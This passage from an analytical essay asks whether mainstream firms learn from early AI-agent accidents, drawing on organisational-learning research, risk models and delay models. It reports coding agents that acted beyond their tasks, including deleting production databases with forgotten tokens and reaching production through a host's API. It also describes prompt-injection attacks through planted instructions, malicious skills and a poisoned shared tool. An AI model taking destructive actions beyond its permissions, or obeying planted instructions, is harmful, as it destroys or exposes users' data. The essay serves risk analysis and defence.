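However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* argues that the usual statistical method, which Madsen and Desai also used, can show learning where there is none. The method relates each outcome to running totals of past successes and past failures. The launches an organisation made while its failure total stood at three, for example, must be a run of successes followed by a single failure, because that failure raises the total to four. So within each run the failure always comes last, when the success total is highest. This makes failures look more likely as successes accumulate, and the calculation compensates by making past failures appear to reduce the chance of another. This can happen even if every outcome is pure chance.

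The paper demonstrates the problem by simulating 1,000 series of 1,000 outcomes, with a 1% chance of failure each time and no learning. The usual method still produced "significant" results in most of them. An improved method, which measures how one outcome affects the next few, produced no direct evidence of learning from failure in data on liver transplants. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation made another failure more likely. The paper lists well-known studies of railroads, airlines and heart surgeons among those that used similar models.

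This weakens the rocket evidence considerably, but more for learning from an organisation's own failures than for learning from others' failures. The same arithmetic applies less directly to others' failures, because the running total of those failures doesn't include the organisation's own outcomes. The transplant data also concern learning from one's own failures. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on Madsen and Desai's result until someone repeats it with a better method.

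The closest parallel to AI agent failures comes from a study of data breaches. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance Evidence from Data Breaches*, found that companies that had not been breached themselves had fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls after a peer was breached. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the company's accounts could go unnoticed. The result held when Ashraf counted only weaknesses related to IT, which can include giving too many people access to a financial system. After a peer's breach, the companies were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

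Ashraf controlled for unobserved differences between companies, including differences that change over time, which makes it less likely that better-run companies happened to be in industries with more breaches. He also avoided the main problem with the rocket study by relating a company's controls to breaches at other companies. But the measure covers controls on financial reporting, and a company could improve these while leaving a powerful token in a file that a coding agent can read. It could also appoint a security expert mostly to reassure investors. The study is good evidence that companies respond to other companies' breaches, but weaker evidence that the response prevents accidents.

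### When firms learn most

Banks learned more from trouble at nearby banks, which Kim and Miner interpret as evidence that accessible and applicable lessons are valuable. Location matters little for software companies, but using the same product could have a similar effect. A large firm that hosts its data with Railway can check its tokens the day it reads Crane's post, while a firm that runs its own servers first has to work out what the equivalent of those tokens is in its own systems, and may never do so.

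Firms also pay attention to the firms they compare themselves with. Dahlin and colleagues report that train companies with more accidents than their peers learned more from the peers' accidents than from their own, although this is one of the railroad studies whose method is in doubt. Banks compare themselves with other banks, so if a rival bank's agent deleted customer records, the board would probably ask about it at the next meeting. The same accident at a three-person startup might not reach the board.

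The severity and publicity of a failure also matter. Dahlin and colleagues report that accidents with higher costs or more injuries led to larger reductions in later accidents. Train companies also invested more in safety, for example in new track, after accidents that received more press coverage. The agent failures were widely publicized but not very severe, at least by a large company's standards. PocketOS's customers had serious problems for a weekend, but the data was recovered, and the sums involved would be small for a multinational.

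A good outcome can also remove the motive to learn. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA investigated only briefly because the mission succeeded. A similar loss of foam destroyed Columbia the following year and killed its crew of seven. According to strategy+business, investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes, and organisations are generally bad at learning from near misses and small failures.

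This seems to conflict with Kim and Miner's finding that near-failures taught banks more than failures did. The findings may differ because people regarded the events differently. A bank that nearly collapses has obviously been in trouble, but NASA counted the Atlantis mission as a success. Lemkin and Crane both treated their accidents as disasters at the time, though they later got their data back, so their cases are probably more like the banks'. When an engineer notices that an agent has deleted the wrong table and quietly restores it, the case is more like the Atlantis mission, and other firms are unlikely to hear about it.

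A firm is more likely to see a lesson as relevant if the accident involved systems like its own. But Mitsuhashi (2012) studied errors at Japanese companies that run nuclear power plants and found support for the idea that managers learn less from an outside event when it closely resembles one they already know about. Something similar could happen with agents. Many technology chiefs had already read about Replit when PocketOS lost its database, and some may have seen the PocketOS incident as another story about an AI deleting data and so missed that a forgotten token had let an agent in staging delete live data, which was new.

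How a firm explains the accident also matters. Dahlin and colleagues review a study in which heart surgeons improved after other surgeons' failures, though its statistical method is also in doubt. They suggest that the surgeons attributed those failures to something the others did, and so saw something they could avoid. On this account, blaming the user can help if the observer then asks whether he does the same thing. Using the user's mistake to dismiss the accident, a form of distancing, has the opposite effect.

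An entire industry can take a lesson seriously and later forget it. After the loss of a Delta rocket in 1986, launch companies inspected their existing boosters' wiring, ran new tests, and developed procedures and special tools to protect the wiring. The same problem recurred 12 years later, according to The Space Review. Companies with agents have one advantage, because some fixes don't depend on anyone's memory the way a rule in a staff handbook does. For example, a token that can only change web domains still can't delete a database after the engineer who created the token has left.

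### Without a shared regulator

The strongest objection to using these studies is that the firms in them were in the same or closely related industries, and many answered to the same authorities. Bank regulators rate banks and close the ones that fail. Launch failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Listed US companies must report material weaknesses. A startup whose agent deletes its own records often has no comparable duty to disclose it, and a hobbyist who loses his emails has even less reason to write a report.

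Much of the motive for caution may also come from institutions that firms share. *The Economic Cost of Cybersecurity Breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) looked at capital markets, auditors and insurers, and found that a breach at one company had significant negative effects on others in its industry that had not been breached. So the companies in Ashraf's study may have improved their controls partly because investors were nervous and auditors had started asking harder questions. An accident at PocketOS is unlikely to affect a large retailer's share price.

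One reply is that a shared technology can partly replace a shared industry. In Kim and Miner's study, banks benefited from trouble at thrifts, which belonged to a different industry but did similar business. A startup and a retailer have less in common than a bank and a thrift, but both may use the same coding tool with the same kind of token, and the accident would happen in that part of their business. The retailer also has auditors and insurers, who can ask about agents wherever the accident took place. These are population-level actors, meaning that they influence many organisations at once, and how much they do in practice is a separate question.

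Voluntary accounts can also be very detailed. Within days, Crane published a timeline, the command that deleted the volume and the agent's explanation. Few companies would put so much in a compulsory filing. But nobody checks such an account before it spreads. Crane and Railway each published an account of what happened to the backups, and the accounts still conflict. After the Columbia shuttle disaster, by contrast, a commission conducted more than 200 interviews to establish what had happened.

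The objection is therefore weakest when the victim has explained the accident in detail and the reader uses the same product, and much stronger when the victim is a hobbyist and the firm that might learn is a bank that has different software and suppliers and has never heard of him. Ashraf concludes that regulators could reduce companies' exposure to cyber risk by making it easier to disclose incidents. That would help little if companies learned just as well from whatever happened to become public.

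## The view that firms dismiss early failures as amateur error

A company can know every detail of someone else's accident and still decide that it has nothing to learn, if its managers find a difference, real or imagined, between the victim and themselves. They might say that the startup had no security team, or that its founder believed whatever his agent told him. This is called distancing. In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods treat it as a barrier to learning that affects even very good organisations.

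If large firms dismiss agent failures as amateur error, better reporting won't make them safer, because they already know about the failures and think the lessons don't apply to them.

### A fire that "couldn't happen here"

Richard Cook, a physician, and David Woods, a professor of ergonomics, base their argument on a chemical fire that they studied as outside consultants. Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe the case in detail in *Behind Human Error* (2010). The fire broke out during maintenance on an expensive machine in the clean room of a large American high-technology factory. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out by shutting off the flow of chemicals. Nobody was injured, but the fire may have cost the company more than a million dollars.

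Investigators searching the company's files found that a very similar fire had broken out at one of its plants in another country earlier that year. The official report on that fire had circulated slowly, but people at the American plant had heard about it informally as soon as it happened, and their safety specialists had reviewed it. The specialists noted that the other plant was abroad, used a slightly different model of machine and had different systems for containing fires. They decided that such a fire "couldn't happen here" and did not look for similar hazards in their own plant. The machine operators thought that the workers overseas were less skilled and less careful because they weren't American.

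Some of these differences were real, but they were the wrong ones to look at. A plant's location doesn't make its chemicals less flammable, and a system for containing fires only matters once a fire has started. To rule out a fire of their own, the specialists would have had to find out what started the other fire and check that their plant didn't have the same problem.

Their own fire changed how they saw the earlier one, which "suddenly became critically important information". But people kept distancing themselves from failure. Workers on other shifts in the same area of the plant blamed the fire on the lower skills of the shift that had it, and people elsewhere in the factory thought the workers involved had been inattentive. Woods and colleagues found no evidence that skills differed between shifts or countries, and one of those involved was among the better workers.

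The company's formal investigation made this worse. Policy required findings within days, so the investigators focused on problems they could fix quickly, such as chemical lines that were labeled outside the machine but not inside it. They also recommended faster reports, although the plant had known about the overseas fire all along.

Cook and Woods looked more broadly at how people did the work. Maintenance required two workers so that one could watch the other for mistakes, but some steps needed them on opposite sides of the machine, where neither could see what the other was doing. The visit also got staff thinking more generally, and one manager noticed that the company's strict rules for the flammable chemical covered its tanks, pipes and valves but did not apply inside the machine. He proposed extending them so that workers would remove the chemical before starting maintenance. A large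 company could easily have a similar gap with agents if it reviews its employees' access every quarter but never checks the tokens their agents use.

Woods and colleagues write that the company eventually got past its distancing. Despite its excellent safety record and heavy investment in safety, it needed a fire of its own and help from two outsiders to do so. The good record was part of the problem, because fires had become so rare that many operators had never experienced one.

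This is a single case, told by consultants who were also part of the remedy. But other safety researchers describe the same habit. Dekker (2017) describes an organisation where new operators broke the rules as an initiation rite when they qualified on a new machine. Other departments called this a "training problem" and took no interest, though all their operators had once been new. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, attributes failures to learn partly to the feeling that "that couldn't happen to us; we operate differently". It notes that the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had precursors at a Swiss plant in 1974 and an American one in 1977.

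These researchers chose their examples because somebody had failed to learn, so the examples don't show how common distancing is. Ashraf found that companies improved their controls after a peer's data breach, which suggests that distancing is far from universal. Still, the chemical fire is worrying for anyone who expects large firms to learn from startups. The two plants belonged to the same company and used nearly the same machine, yet staff found enough differences to dismiss the first fire. A bank that hears about an agent failure in a hobbyist's inbox can point to many more differences.

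### Who got the blame

After the Replit accident, The Stack reported a "furious debate about who, or what, is at fault". The Stack itself asked whether Lemkin was stupid, gullible or just trolling for attention, suggested that he hadn't read the manual, and called the affair a social media storm "in a vibe-coded teacup". It also asked whether anyone should use an agent in a serious software project without a staging environment or very robust redundancy. That question is useful for any company with agents, but a reader who stopped at the jokes about Lemkin would probably miss it.

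Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not publicly blame his customer. Lemkin remained enthusiastic about such tools. He wrote that they were about a year old at most and improving very fast, and that they would be "awesome" in another six to nine months. Blaming the accident on an immature product can have the same effect as blaming an amateur, because a firm may assume that next year's version is safe and never check what its agents can delete.

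The PocketOS accident produced a similar argument. By calling the agent a "rogue customer AI", Railway blamed the model and PocketOS and omitted its own API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway later changed the API, so its engineers evidently saw a problem there too. Crane put most of the blame on Railway and Cursor, although his company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

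Each party was partly right, because the accident had several causes. Woods and colleagues argue that when an accident has many contributors, the choice of which to focus on is largely social. That choice also determines what others learn. Blaming a careless customer lets Railway's other customers relax, and blaming Railway does the same for companies that use a different host.

However, all of this is public comment from journalists, vendors and the people who lost data, and it doesn't show what mainstream firms concluded internally. A security chief might laugh at Lemkin online and then check her company's databases, or thank Crane for his warning and do nothing. We know what staff at the American plant thought of the overseas fire only because their company let two researchers in to ask them.

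Good evidence on agents would have to come from inside firms too, for example by comparing the permissions on their tokens before and after the news about PocketOS. A simpler check, taken from ESReDA's diagnostic questions, is to ask people whether they can name a recent incident at another site that led them to change something. If nobody at a firm can name one, the firm may be dismissing other people's accidents or may not be hearing about them.

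### When a firm is right to dismiss an accident

Some firms have already removed several of the causes of the early failures by giving their agents narrow credentials, separating their test and production environments and regularly restoring their backups. They would waste their engineers' time if they launched a full review whenever a startup's accident went viral.

*Could It Happen Here* (2017), published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says a company can answer worried stakeholders with "It couldn't happen here" if it gives its reasons. It adds that "much safer" is usually a wiser claim than "safe". ESReDA similarly treats "that couldn't happen to us" as a warning sign when people don't explain why.

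A firm can test its explanation by asking whether it has verified that each cause of the accident is absent from its own systems. A written policy doesn't count as verification. PocketOS also had written safety rules for its agent, and Dekker lists "We've got a procedure to cover that" among the reasons organisations give for rejecting changes. If nobody has checked for a cause, the firm should assume it is present.

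Suppose engineers at a large retailer with 10,000 tokens read about PocketOS and are confident that they work more carefully than a small startup. The table uses invented results to show what they might find if they checked.

| Cause at PocketOS | The retailer's first answer | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a powerful token | "We keep tokens in a vault" | Search every file that agents can open | Present: 14 tokens in old scripts |
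| The token could delete production data | "We issue narrow tokens" | List the permissions of each token found | Present: 2 of the 14 can delete |
| An agent in the test environment could reach production | "Our test network is separate" | Send harmless requests to production from the test environment, both directly and through the cloud provider's API | Present, but only through the API |
| The API deleted data without delay or approval | "Our provider asks us to confirm" | Try to delete a dummy database through the API | Absent: a person has to approve |
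| The usual backups disappeared with the data | "We have backups" | Restore one from storage that no agent's token can reach | Absent: restored in four hours |
| The agent acted beyond its task | "We use a newer model" | No check can rule this out | Assume present |

The retailer is right about the accident itself. An agent that tried to delete the retailer's production database would have to wait for a person's approval, and if someone approved by mistake, the company could restore the data in four hours. But the engineers were wrong about three of the causes, including the separation between test and production, which they would probably have been surest of. The network was separate, as they said, but an agent could bypass that separation through the provider's API, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

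The engineers might reply that one verified safeguard is enough. Woods and colleagues themselves give this argument some support, because they describe an accident as the result of several factors, each of them necessary, so removing any one prevents that accident. Dekker would reply that failures can happen in other ways. The two tokens that can delete data can probably also overwrite or copy it, and the retailer has only verified that the provider asks for approval before a deletion. An attacker who hijacked an agent with one of these tokens could steal customers' records without deleting anything. The retailer can dismiss the risk of a repeat of PocketOS, but it still needs to replace the tokens.

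The last row of the table is also a problem for anyone who blames the model. A rogue agent, which people often blame for these accidents, is the one cause that no firm can show to be absent. A newer model may go beyond its task less often, but the retailer would need to watch it for a very long time to establish that it never does, and by then it would probably have switched to another model.

The checks also have to be thorough. If 100 of the retailer's 10,000 tokens could delete production data, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Where providers make permissions available, a program that reads them for every token is better. The result goes out of date as soon as somebody creates a new token, so the retailer has to repeat the search.

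Checking can be worthwhile even for a firm that is probably safe. Suppose the retailer runs twenty agents and is 90% sure that none of them can delete anything important. If it's wrong, the expected harm is $50,000 a year per agent, as in the earlier invented example, or $1 million in total. A 10% chance of being wrong is therefore an expected loss of $100,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of checking.

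### How blame affects other companies' share prices

How people explain an accident may affect how much pressure other firms feel to act on it. In *Understanding the Economic Consequences of Information Security Incidents on Companies*, a paper for the International Conference on Information Systems, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied stock prices in China after 177 information security incidents at 116 companies. They also looked at 16,801 industry peers, presumably counting many more than once, since China has only a few thousand listed companies.

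The incidents lowered the share prices of the companies that had them and also affected their peers, an effect economists call a spillover. When people attributed an incident to a managerial failure rather than a technical flaw, the company lost more, but the spillover was weaker. Defensive responses such as denial also increased the company's losses and reduced the spillover, compared with responses such as compensation.

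We'd expect this if investors practise distancing, because bad management looks like one company's problem, whereas a technical flaw could be in everyone's software. If investors treated agent failures the same way, a startup's larger competitors would worry less about a failure blamed on a careless founder than about one blamed on the host's overly powerful tokens. A vendor that blamed its customer might then also reassure everyone else, whether or not it meant to.

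But Wei and colleagues measured share prices, which reflect what investors expect, not whether any peer changed its security. A peer might have fixed its systems or done nothing, however far its shares fell. The weaker spillover may also reflect a sensible judgement about risk rather than a failure to learn. If several companies run the same flawed software, a breach at one is bad news for the rest, while one company's poor management may tell us little about its competitors.

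The findings are more useful as evidence about incentives. If pressure from investors and auditors helps explain the improved controls that Ashraf found, firms would face less of that pressure when a failure is blamed on bad management. But an accident at a startup like PocketOS may create little such pressure anyway.

### Survivors and near misses

Even a firm that wants to learn can misjudge the risk. Management scholar Jerker Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that risky practices can look good because we mostly see the companies that survived them.

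Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 startups restrict their agents and all grow by 10% in a year. Another 1,000 give their agents broad access. Half of these grow by 40%, while the other half have serious accidents, shrink by 20% and close. Average growth is 10% in both groups. But a large firm that looks at the surviving startups sees 500 permissive ones that grew by 40% and 1,000 cautious ones that grew by 10%. It could easily conclude that broad access makes companies grow faster and that the few accidents it has read about must have happened to incompetent people.

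Denrell's argument fits AI agents only partly, because the press eagerly covered the failures at Replit and PocketOS and their victims survived. The bias is probably stronger for less dramatic failures, such as when a company quietly abandons a project after an agent corrupts some records. Nobody invites that company to present a case study, so a firm that asks around will mostly hear from companies whose agents work well.

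Management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people can read a near miss as proof that a system is safe, even when only luck prevented the harm. NASA made this mistake with the shuttle's foam insulation. Pieces had broken off on several flights before the Columbia disaster, and ESReDA notes that NASA came to regard this as normal. Each safe landing made the next loss of foam seem less important, although nobody had made the heat shield more resistant to impact. Sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

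Firms may also wrongly dismiss a failure because the lost data was recovered. After Lemkin got his records back, Masad told users that Replit had backups and could restore an entire project with one click. The rollback worked, but it only showed that Replit could undo that particular deletion. It didn't stop an agent from deleting live data again. Replit evidently understood this, because it also started to separate the databases.

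The recovery at PocketOS is less reassuring, because it is a single case and the data took days to return. Another Railway customer who concluded from it that deleted volumes can always be recovered would have much less reason for confidence than one who had restored a volume in a planned test.

Firms may be most tempted to make this mistake when the failure is their own. Suppose one of the retailer's agents deletes a table in its first year, an engineer restores it from a backup, and his manager is pleased that the backups work. Beforehand, the manager thought the agent was equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of deleting something each year, and that restoring a backup was equally likely to work 50% or 90% of the time. The successful restoration should raise his confidence in the more reliable backups from 50% to about 64%, while the deletion should raise his belief in the more dangerous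 agent from 50% to about 91%. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that the agent is dangerous than that the backups are reliable.

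## The view that caution only postpones the harm

A ban on AI agents lowers a company's exposure immediately, but it does not make the agents the company uses once the ban ends any safer. Samsung Electronics banned ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023, about a month after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information to a chatbot. It later clarified that the ban would be temporary, according to Fortune (2023). Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that Samsung's appliance-making division would officially allow those three tools from June 12, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea would also get access to Codex, a coding agent.

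In 2023 Samsung worried about what its employees typed into a chatbot, and three years later it was giving them a tool that can also run commands. The Korea Herald's *Samsung bets on AI to reinvent how it works* reports that the group also planned to strengthen its security framework and was training about 2,300 executives. Outsiders can't tell whether these measures make the average employee's use of AI safer than it was before the ban. Samsung was also reacting to its own leak, so the case only illustrates how a ban can end.

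People who think caution only postpones harm similarly expect that firms that hold back after reading about a startup's deleted database will later use agents widely, with the same broad credentials.

### The case against bans

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and finds that they have similar abilities in most respects. Attackers can plant instructions for either one, and both need broad access to a user's accounts to be useful. Trend Micro concludes that the risks are inherent to agents in general. It argues that perfectly configuring and patching every copy of OpenClaw would make the fundamental risks harder to exploit but would not remove them. If so, a firm that bans OpenClaw and buys a different agent two years later will face much the same dangers.

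But the comparison also shows how much the setup matters. ChatGPT Agent typically asks the user to confirm critical actions and refuses to make bank transfers, while OpenClaw can act without any approval. All three early accidents happened without an enforced confirmation step. So a risk that all agents share can still be far smaller at a firm that requires approval. Trend Micro itself recommends narrow permissions and human oversight of high-impact actions. It also sells security software, which its article promotes at the end, and the claim that good configuration is never quite enough gives even careful customers a reason to buy it.

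Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, published in March 2026, argues more directly against bans. It calls blocking one tool after another "an expensive delay" and compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT, which some firms banned three years earlier. Employees used ChatGPT anyway, and most organisations have since adopted the same kind of tool, often Microsoft's Copilot.

Something similar happened with OpenClaw within months. Microsoft was among the companies that restricted it on their own networks, according to Adversa AI. But Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) reports that in June Microsoft presented Scout, a personal agent built on OpenClaw. Scout does differ from the tool Microsoft restricted, though. Each of its agents has its own identity, and companies can restrict what it reaches, according to TechSpot.

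Adversa AI wants companies to experiment in isolation instead. A company would run the agent on made-up data, leave fake passwords where the agent can find them, give it ambiguous tasks and planted instructions, and record what it does. The company would learn things about its own setup that it couldn't learn from a ban. However, Adversa AI sells automated attack tests for agents, so it profits when companies experiment. Much of its argument is also about lost business. It describes an unnamed startup whose agent books three to five sales meetings a week for about $25 a month, which isn't evidence about safety.

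The argument is stronger when employees use agents without approval, which a ban can encourage. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw deployments that their IT department hadn't approved. As an invented example, if a group of firms bans agents and cancels 10,000 planned deployments, but employees set up 1,000 unapproved ones that are each five times as dangerous, the ban removes only half of the expected harm. Employees who hide their agents are also unlikely to report near misses, so the firms learn less.

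### A model of delay

Delay moves harm to a later date, while prevention removes it. A simple model helps to tell them apart. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the number of agents that a group of mainstream firms runs in the first, second and third years of adoption, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the harm per deployment in those years. Total harm is then

H = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + n₃h₃

and so on for as many years as adoption lasts.

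Now suppose the firms postpone the whole path by d years. They go through the same stages, but models, attackers and products have changed by then. Each year of delay multiplies the harm from the same deployment by g. If g is 0.7, a deployment does 30% less harm when it happens a year later. The delayed path causes total harm of g^d × H. If the firms also learn something that removes a share L of the harm from every deployment, the total is (1 − L) × g^d × H.

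For example, suppose the firms run 10,000 agents in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 90,000 in the third, and each agent causes 0.01 units of harm. If a unit is $1 million, that harm equals the $10,000 per deployment in the earlier example with human approval. Without a delay, total harm is 140,000 × 0.01, or 1,400 units. The table shows the effect of a one-year delay. Year 3 is the third year of the original plan, by the end of which the delayed firms have completed only two stages.

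| Case | Harm by the end of year 3 | Harm over the full path |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| One-year delay, g = 0.7 | 350 | 980 |
| One-year delay, g = 1 | 500 | 1,400 |
| One-year delay, g = 1.5 | 750 | 2,100 |
| One-year delay, g = 1.3, L = 0.3 | 455 | 1,274 |

At the end of year 3, the delay looks like a success in every row. Even when g is 1.5, the cautious firms have suffered 750 units of harm, about half of what they would have suffered without the delay. But their largest stage is still ahead, and by the time they complete it, they have suffered 700 more units than they would have without the delay. Anyone who compares cautious and permissive firms on a fixed date will therefore tend to overrate caution. They could avoid this by comparing firms at the same stage of adoption, for example in the year when each first runs a thousand agents.

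In the last row, learning slightly outweighs the growing danger. If the firms could have learned the same things without waiting, total harm would have been 980 units, so the delay added 294. It was worthwhile only if they needed the time to learn. In general, a delay with learning beats an immediate start without it if L is greater than 1 − 1/g^d. When g is 1.3, learning has to remove at least 23% of the harm to justify a one-year delay and 41% to justify a two-year delay.

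The comparison over the full path assumes that firms eventually run all the deployments they postponed. If something much safer replaces today's agents at the end of year 3, firms that started a year late never reach the stage with 90,000 risky deployments. With g at 1 until then, the delay prevents 900 units of harm. Waiting can therefore prevent harm if the dangerous period ends on a date that doesn't depend on when a firm starts, but a firm should count on this only if it has a reason to expect such a date.

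### What makes a later deployment safer or more dangerous

This argument depends most on whether g is above or below 1, but g is very hard to measure. Measuring it would require incident and deployment counts for the same kind of agent in different years, and firms seldom publish either. We can at least identify what raises or lowers g.

Better models can lower g by making fewer mistakes, and so can safer default settings, such as the delay Railway added to deletions through its API. Controls also improve when firms test them, because an untested backup or approval step may fail when needed. Most of this requires the waiting firm only to buy the newer product, which is the best argument for waiting.

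But firms tend to give better models more to do. Suppose a year's progress halves the number of mistakes per action, the average agent takes twice as many actions, and each mistake does 30% more damage because firms have widened agents' permissions. Then g is 0.5 × 2 × 1.3, or 1.3, even though the model has become twice as reliable. Surveys give some evidence on whether firms are widening permissions, but it is complicated enough to need separate treatment.

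Attackers improve as well. Trend Micro found members of a criminal forum discussing how to use OpenClaw skills to support botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A firm that first deploys agents in two years will face criminals who have practised on earlier users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that a single model release, such as that of Anthropic's Mythos, can change the risk for everyone simply by giving agents new capabilities, even if the model has no flaw.

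Rushing to catch up can also raise g. The model assumes that late firms repeat every stage of adoption at the original pace, but they may go faster. Suppose they skip the first stage and start with 40,000 deployments, followed by 90,000 the next year. This saves them only 100 of the 1,400 units, because the first stage is the smallest. If haste makes each remaining deployment more than about 8% more dangerous, they end up worse off. They also lose their best chance to discover a forgotten token while few agents can use it.

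### Learning without deploying

If firms can learn about the harms of agents only by using them, they learn nothing by waiting. Gans (2024) explores this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which models a regulator who doesn't know whether AI is harmful. The more people use AI in the first of two periods, the more likely a real harm is to come to light. If nobody uses it, the regulator starts the second period with the same beliefs.

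Early adoption can be worthwhile even for a pessimist, because it reveals whether the damage is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 40% chance of also causing damage of 3 in each period. Adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). If it turns out to cause damage, the regulator stops it. There is a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case society gains another 1 in the second period, or 0.6 on average. The average total over both periods is 0.4, ignoring any discount for the later benefit, compared with 0 for never adopting.

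The result depends on adoption being reversible. In Gans's model, if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should be more cautious than one that can't learn at all, because part of any harm it discovers will continue. Similarly, a firm that has dismissed half its claims staff and rebuilt the department around agents can't easily go back, even if the agents turn out to be dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Gans attributes the difference mainly to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time reveals harms whether or not anyone uses the technology, as if researchers could find them in a laboratory.

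Early users partly settle this disagreement for a mainstream firm. The firm doesn't have to use agents itself to learn about harms that appear only in real use, because Lemkin, Crane and thousands of OpenClaw owners have already used them. From the firm's point of view, this is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, so waiting can be informative. Both papers are about society as a whole, however, and society still bears the early users' losses. The firm also learns only about harms that can happen to a small user, so a startup's accident won't show a bank which of its old scripts contain a powerful token.

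*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a limited pilot and waiting. In its model, a firm's gain from AI is the firm's own capability multiplied by the quality of the AI available, and waiting for better AI doesn't build that capability. Suppose that next year's AI has a quality of 10, the firm's capability is 1, and full deployment costs 8. A firm that waits will gain 10, or 2 after the cost of deployment. If a pilot this year raises its capability to 1.3, it will gain 13, or 5 after that cost, so the pilot is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.

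Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models profits and leaves out accidents. His model still matters for safety because he defines capability to include evaluating and governing agents, which firms also need to do to prevent accidents. But a pilot teaches these skills only if it is realistic. Yue tested her agent on a toy inbox, and its success there gave her false confidence in it.

What a firm learns can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models research on the safety of advanced AI, not companies' use of AI, but the same problem can arise in companies. In one version of its model, safety knowledge loses a fixed fraction of its value, such as half, with each step in capability. Learning first is best if the knowledge keeps its full value and research is equally productive at any time. Otherwise, it may be better to learn later, when there are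 more capable models to study.

In the last row of the table, the firms' learning removes 30% of the harm. If that learning loses half its value before they deploy, L falls to 0.15 and total harm rises from 1,274 to 1,547 units, which is worse than not waiting. Lessons about credentials should last longer than lessons about how to word instructions, which may not work on the next model.

### Failures that appear only at scale

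Some failures can't happen to a hobbyist with one agent, so firms can't learn about them from hobbyists. The accidents at Replit, at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox each involved one agent working for one user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes failures that arise only when agents interact or when many of them share something.

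The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Fifteen agents can form 105 pairs, while the 150,000 agents that Gartner forecasts for a large company in 2028 could form about 11 billion. Most pairs would never exchange a message, but nobody could test even a small fraction of the ones that might.

A chain of agents can fail even when each one does its own job reasonably well. Suppose one agent summarises a supplier's contract, a second reads only the summary and approves an invoice, and a third pays it. If the summary leaves out a condition on payment, the second agent can't know about it, so the firm could pay the invoice even if it had tested each agent separately and found nothing wrong. A similar omission may have occurred inside Yue's single agent, if she is right that a summary dropped her instruction. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*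 (2026) studied handoffs between agents, along with agents that compete for shared resources, and found that existing safeguards on individual agents can't prevent the resulting failures by themselves.

Reid and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that reaches many companies through a shared tool. An attacker changes a popular tool, such as a translation service, so that its answers contain hidden instructions. Some agents follow the instructions, while others pass them on in summaries to agents at partner companies. Within hours, agents are following them at dozens of organisations with no business ties to one another. The malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace were a small-scale version of the first step. One add-on could reach many users, though it didn't need to spread from agent to agent to do so.

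Few mainstream firms have yet used agents in ways that could produce the more complicated failures. Reid and colleagues consulted people at marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that organisations had many agents in mid-2026 but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools that split a task among several helpers. One reason to take the postponement view seriously is that a good safety record with separate agents is weak evidence about what will happen after a firm connects them. But the consultation was small and selective, and because firms rarely connect agents on purpose, most warnings about large networks of agents rest on laboratory work and hypothetical cases.

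Shared flaws are easier to reason about. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure each year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms will have one in a year, and the number will hardly ever exceed twenty. If all the firms instead use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that affects everyone, the average is still ten failures a year, but there are usually none and occasionally a thousand at once. Vendors' support staff could help ten firms over a year but would struggle to help a thousand at once, so each failure would probably last longer and do more harm. The model of delay leaves this out because it multiplies the number of deployments by a fixed harm for each.

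A shared flaw also prevents firms from learning from one another's failures in time if it affects them all at once. When ten firms out of 1,000 fail first, the other 990 can still take precautions.

It is uncertain how closely the failures of real agents are linked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw at one of them could affect very many applications, though the paper also recognises factors that reduce the danger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the failures of agents on the same base model as almost perfectly correlated. That assumption seems too strong for accidents like the one at PocketOS, which also required a misplaced token and a host that deleted data immediately. It is more plausible for a flaw in the model itself, such as a planted instruction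 that every copy follows.

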